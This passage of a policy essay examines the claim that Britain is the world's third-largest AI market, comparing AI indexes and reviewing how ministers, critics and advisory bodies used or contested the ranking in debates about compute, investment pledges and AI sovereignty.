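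The sixth edition, published with the Observer newspaper in 2025, left the top four unchanged. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*, a summary by a Slovenian company, lists South Korea fifth and France sixth. Taiwan News reports that this edition covered 93 countries and used 108 indicators, down from 122 the year before, and that Taiwan came 16th, ahead of India. Stanford's 2025 release ranked India third. Singapore, third in Tortoise's index, had been tenth in Stanford's the year before. The two indexes consistently agree only on first and second place. Because their other rankings differ so much, the difference between third and fifth in either index is weak evidence of how countries compare.

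### Computing power and DeepMind

Britain ranks much lower on some of the measures inside these indexes. Developers need enormous computing power to train advanced AI models. In 2023, an independent review for the British government found that the country had only 1.4% of the world's computing capacity, which put it tenth. Government Transformation and Raconteur report that Britain rose from 24th for infrastructure in Tortoise's index in 2023 to 17th in 2024. This suggests some improvement, though the ranking covers more than computing power, and 17th is still a weak position for a country that wants to build its own models.

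AI research is one of Britain's strengths, but much of it comes from one company. Britain's share of the world's most-cited AI papers is 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it, so DeepMind accounts for nearly three-quarters of Britain's share. Leaving out any country's best laboratory would lower that country's share, and DeepMind's researchers in London are as much a part of British science as those at Oxford or Cambridge. But Google decides what DeepMind works on and how much of it to publish. If Google moved the most important projects to California, Britain could lose most of its standing in AI research even if its universities remained as good as they are now.

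## How the claim was checked, and what it did in policy

No fact-checking organisation seems to have published a check of the claim that Britain is the world's third-largest AI market. Searches found no check by the charity Full Fact or by *More or Less*, the BBC's radio programme about statistics, and no freedom of information requests asking where the ranking came from. The searches could have missed a check by BBC Verify, Channel 4's FactCheck or the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official watchdog for government figures.

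Full Fact was following AI policy at the time. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), which Full Fact first released a month after Kyle's foreword, criticised ministers for refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In Parliament, MPs on the Commons science committee discussed a related subject that December. Kendall (2025) had agreed to write to them about how DSIT would measure success, including "global leadership" in AI, but this concerned future success rather than the source of the existing ranking.

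Journalists mostly repeated the claim. *Britain's 10 biggest AI companies* (UKTN, 2025) opened with it, eight months after the same site had reported that Britain was fourth for AI investment. The article does warn that what counts as an AI company is "a matter of interpretation". The meaning of "market" is also open to interpretation.

Nobody checked the claim, probably for two reasons. Kyle gave no figure or source, so a fact-checker would have had to work out what he meant before testing it. The Conservatives had also claimed credit for the ranking, so they had little reason to challenge it.

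### Sunak's "strong foundations"

Sunak's Royal Society speech in October 2023 had three parts: keeping the public safe, working with other countries, and making sure everyone in Britain benefits from AI. The ranking came in the last part, first in a list of "strong foundations" that also included access to capital and visas for skilled migrants. He then announced or recalled spending that included almost £1 billion on a supercomputer and £2.5 billion on quantum computers.

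Sunak argued against early regulation in the first part, for reasons that did not depend on Britain's ranking. He said that he would always have a presumption in favour of innovation, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

The same is true of the AI Safety Institute, the government body that Sunak set up to test new models for dangers. He argued that AI companies should not judge the safety of their own models and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He said Britain was well placed to do the testing because the companies had already given it privileged access to their models, which no other country had. That access is a much better qualification than being third in the world for tech, since a country could have thousands of start-ups and still be unable to examine advanced models.

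The ranking may have helped Sunak indirectly, because people who believe the country is doing well under its present rules have less reason to want new ones. But he never gave protecting Britain's third place as a reason to put off legislation.

### Third, but at risk of falling behind

In his foreword to the UK government's action plan, Kyle used the ranking as evidence of success. Two sentences later he warned that Britain "risks falling behind" the advances made in the United States and China. A country in third place is already behind the two leaders, so he presumably meant that the gap was growing. That may well have been true, but a rank can't show it, because Britain could be third whether its AI market were half the size of China's or a hundredth.

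Starmer made the same argument in his foreword to the UK government's response. He called the ranking part of "a position of strength" and then warned that the race was speeding up. Ministers who argue this way can use the ranking to justify their plans as building on success if Britain stays third, or as urgent if it slips.

The government's plans included AI Growth Zones, where companies building data centres get help with planning permission and better access to electricity. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire for the first, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. It also promised to expand the public computing power available to AI researchers and small companies at least twentyfold by 2030.

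Matt Clifford, the adviser Kyle had commissioned to write the plan, argued for these measures without citing the ranking. The strengths he listed for Britain include its universities, its start-ups, the London offices of leading AI companies and the government's work on safety. He argued that Britain risked more by not spending than by spending. If AI progress slowed, he said, Britain would still benefit from the infrastructure and skills. If progress continued, people elsewhere might make the important decisions about science and work for a country with no stake in advanced AI.

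How good a bet this is depends largely on what the infrastructure would be worth if progress slowed. Clifford expected "large benefits" even then, but the bet is worse if the data centres would stand half empty. The size of Britain's AI market matters somewhat, because British buyers will need computing power, but they could buy it from abroad. Clifford wrote that the country did not have to own or operate all the computing it would use.

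Clifford also wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", which is a goal for the AI sector. Even his advice on buying AI served that goal, since he recommended that the government become "a great customer" and use its purchases to help domestic firms.

### The £100 billion

When an MP asked for a breakdown of DSIT's £100 billion, Narayan began his March 2026 answer with Britain's rankings for investment and start-ups, neither of which provides that breakdown. The £100 billion consists of pledges, probably in large part for data centres, whereas the investment ranking counts money that AI companies have already received.

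In September 2025 the UK government announced that British AI companies had attracted a record £2.9 billion in investment in the previous year. At that rate, they would need more than 34 years to attract £100 billion.

The MP had also asked how much of the money would go to British suppliers and how much to foreign ones. Narayan replied only that investment decisions were a matter for private companies and that the government would encourage investment from which British firms and people could benefit. The split matters because a large investment in Britain can bring British firms much less money than the headline figure. If an American company built a £1 billion data centre in Northumberland and spent £600 million of that on American chips, ministers could announce £1 billion of investment in British AI, but British firms would get at most £400 million, much of it for concrete and cabling.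 If the chips count as AI products, Britain's AI market would grow by £600 million that year, while its AI sector might not grow at all until the data centre opened.

The Guardian investigated the pledges in 2026. According to City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid 'phantom funding' scrutiny*, the newspaper questioned whether the money existed and whether all the data centres were new, and it suggested that nobody had accounted for the promised jobs. The site of one planned supercomputer, 12 miles north of London, was still a scaffolding yard. Asked about another project, officials said they were not actively checking what had been pledged.

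Narayan told City AM that the sums described a pipeline of projects. He said nobody was claiming that Britain already had "sixty-eight billion or whatever" of data centres in operation, but that there were working ones in Lanarkshire and construction had begun in parts of the north-east. This is a reasonable account of how building works. A supercomputer can be built on the site of a scaffolding yard in a few years, and an empty site early in 2026 doesn't show that the company will never build there.

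It is a weaker defence of how ministers presented the money. Most people who hear that a sector has "attracted" £100 billion will assume the money has arrived. And if officials do not audit the pledges, ministers can have little idea what share of the projects in the pipeline will eventually be built.

### What a distant third should do

Several critics of British policy accept that the country ranks third, at least on some measures, but object to what ministers did about it.

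*A Lost Decade?* (Davies, 2024) makes the fullest argument that ministers were wrong to chase a rank. Davies wrote it for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. He grants that Britain is the "best of the rest" behind America and China on some fairly narrow measures, such as the number of start-ups and research citations. But he thinks ministers came to judge success by the size of a loosely defined industry, and so had little to say about what kind of AI the country needed or what it was for. In his view, they offered companies access to national assets such as NHS data without using that access to influence what the companies did, and they made little use of stronger powers, such as blocking takeovers or buying public stakes in important firms.

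Davies's criticism of the measures is well supported. Ministers based their claims from 2021 to 2026 variously on investment, start-ups and unicorns, and never on patients treated or hours of work saved. It is harder to show that the pursuit of rank caused the policies he dislikes. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, years before ministers began saying that Britain was third in AI. Davies also describes other causes, including cuts to public spending and constant political turnover. Between the 2010 election and late 2023, Britain had 11 growth plans or economic strategies, nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. In those conditions, ministers might have adopted similar policies even if they had no interest in rankings.

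His most striking example is computing capacity, where Britain fell from the third-largest share in the world in 2005 to the tenth by 2023, after years of low investment in science and technology. DeepMind gave access to computing power as one reason for selling itself to Google, so the decline mattered for ownership as well as research. The decline is also a better argument for Kyle's twentyfold expansion than the market ranking was.

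In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) described Labour's language on AI as "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential" and warned that the party's approach could strengthen the monopolies of large technology companies. Ministers have since moved some way towards Davies's position, launching a £500 million Sovereign AI fund in 2026 to invest in British start-ups.

Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) calls Britain "a distant third". Kyle had treated the gap as a reason to do more of everything, from data centres to skills. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, thought Britain should instead set priorities, and that the best one was AI talent. British universities produce many AI graduates, researchers often stay in the country where they took their degrees, and English is the field's main language. The institute also thought American restrictions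 on foreign students gave Britain a chance to recruit researchers looking elsewhere.

Relying on talent is a problem because foreign companies can employ it. Chatham House cites DeepMind as an example of London's appeal, but Google owns DeepMind. The institute's partial answer is to make it easier for talented people to start companies in Britain and keep them there. It wants investors to take more risks and universities to demand smaller stakes in companies founded by their students. It also says that Britain has "an underdeveloped investment ecosystem". This is compatible with Britain ranking third for AI investment, because the ranking includes money from foreign funds and Chatham House was worried about British capital lying unused.

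Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, was more dismissive. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, he called the debate about AI sovereignty (a country's ability to make its own choices about AI) "slightly dishonest". He said nobody in their right mind would train a large language model in Britain, because energy was too expensive and the government had sided with copyright holders against AI developers. This is consistent with DeepMind having its headquarters in London, because Google can train its models in data centres anywhere.

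Clegg thinks Britain's reliance on American technology is a serious problem. He would reduce it by running open models, which anyone can download and adapt, on computers in Britain. He acknowledged that the leading open models were Chinese. Using open models might well shrink the British AI market. For example, a bank that pays a Californian company £40 million a year could switch to a free model and pay only for the computing. Britain would then rank lower by market size, even though it had become less dependent on America.

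Clegg also sits on the board of Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and has pledged to build a large one at Loughton in Essex. Nscale would gain customers if British organisations ran open models on British computers, so he is not neutral on that proposal. His low opinion of Britain's importance less obviously helps the company, though Nscale would benefit from cheaper energy.

Ministers reply that they are not trying to make Britain self-sufficient. Leong, answering the peer Beeban Kidron for the government, wrote that the country should build resilience "where it matters most, rather than seeking total self-reliance", and that it needed access to the most capable models. Narayan told City AM that he wanted Britain to gain "strategic leverage" by backing its existing strengths. A world ranking does not measure resilience or leverage, and a country with one indispensable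 company may have more leverage than a country with many replaceable ones.

Researchers at Cambridge doubted that the government was gaining such leverage. In November 2025 the Bennett School (2025) warned that British strategy could lead to "managed dependence". It pointed out that the government's partnerships with large technology companies gave Britain access to the companies' products but did not build Britain's own capabilities.

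### The "high-value AI customer"

In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister and cabinet, sent Narayan a letter about Britain's reliance on foreign AI. The council warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology, Koopman reported when the letter came out on 19 October.

A country that relies on foreign AI suppliers could still be the world's third-largest AI market, and some government targets would push Britain in that direction. When Reeves was Chancellor, a UK government press release set out her plan for Britain to achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7. Faster adoption usually means more spending on AI, whoever supplies it. The target may still be a good one, because a hospital benefits from diagnosing cancer earlier even if the software is American, but faster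 adoption alone will not make Britain less dependent on foreign suppliers.

The council accepted some dependence but wanted ministers to decide which technologies Britain should develop and where it could safely rely on others. It recommended that they map the country's AI infrastructure and put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions. It also wanted them to test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign systems. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) adds that the council defines sovereignty as having enough influence, a more modest aim than self-sufficiency.

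A map would be useful because ministers seem not to know how exposed the country is. Computer Weekly reported that in March 2026 Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told Parliament that his department had not centrally assessed what the US Cloud Act meant for British government data. The Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. By July the risk looked less theoretical. Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the United States had shown it could use an AI "kill switch".

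Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reported in September that British technology executives had also called for action, writing to the government to warn that the country could lose resilience and influence. Their companies might receive some of the £20 billion, so their estimate of what the country needs deserves more suspicion than the council's advice.

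HM Treasury announced its AI package on 24 October, five days after the council's letter became public. The Treasury promised to back British firms and research so that the country would not be "reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". The package included money for chip design in Edinburgh, an AI centre in Manchester and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI fund, bringing the fund to £560 million, less than 3% of what the executives had asked for.

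Much of the package was for security. The Treasury set aside £165 million for defences against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber defence projects and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, formerly Sunak's AI Safety Institute. The £165 million includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which Narayan said would be "a major new global institution". OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the British government's contribution. The credits cost Britain nothing, so they add nothing to its AI market. If the lab still needs those models when the credits run out, it will have to pay for them.
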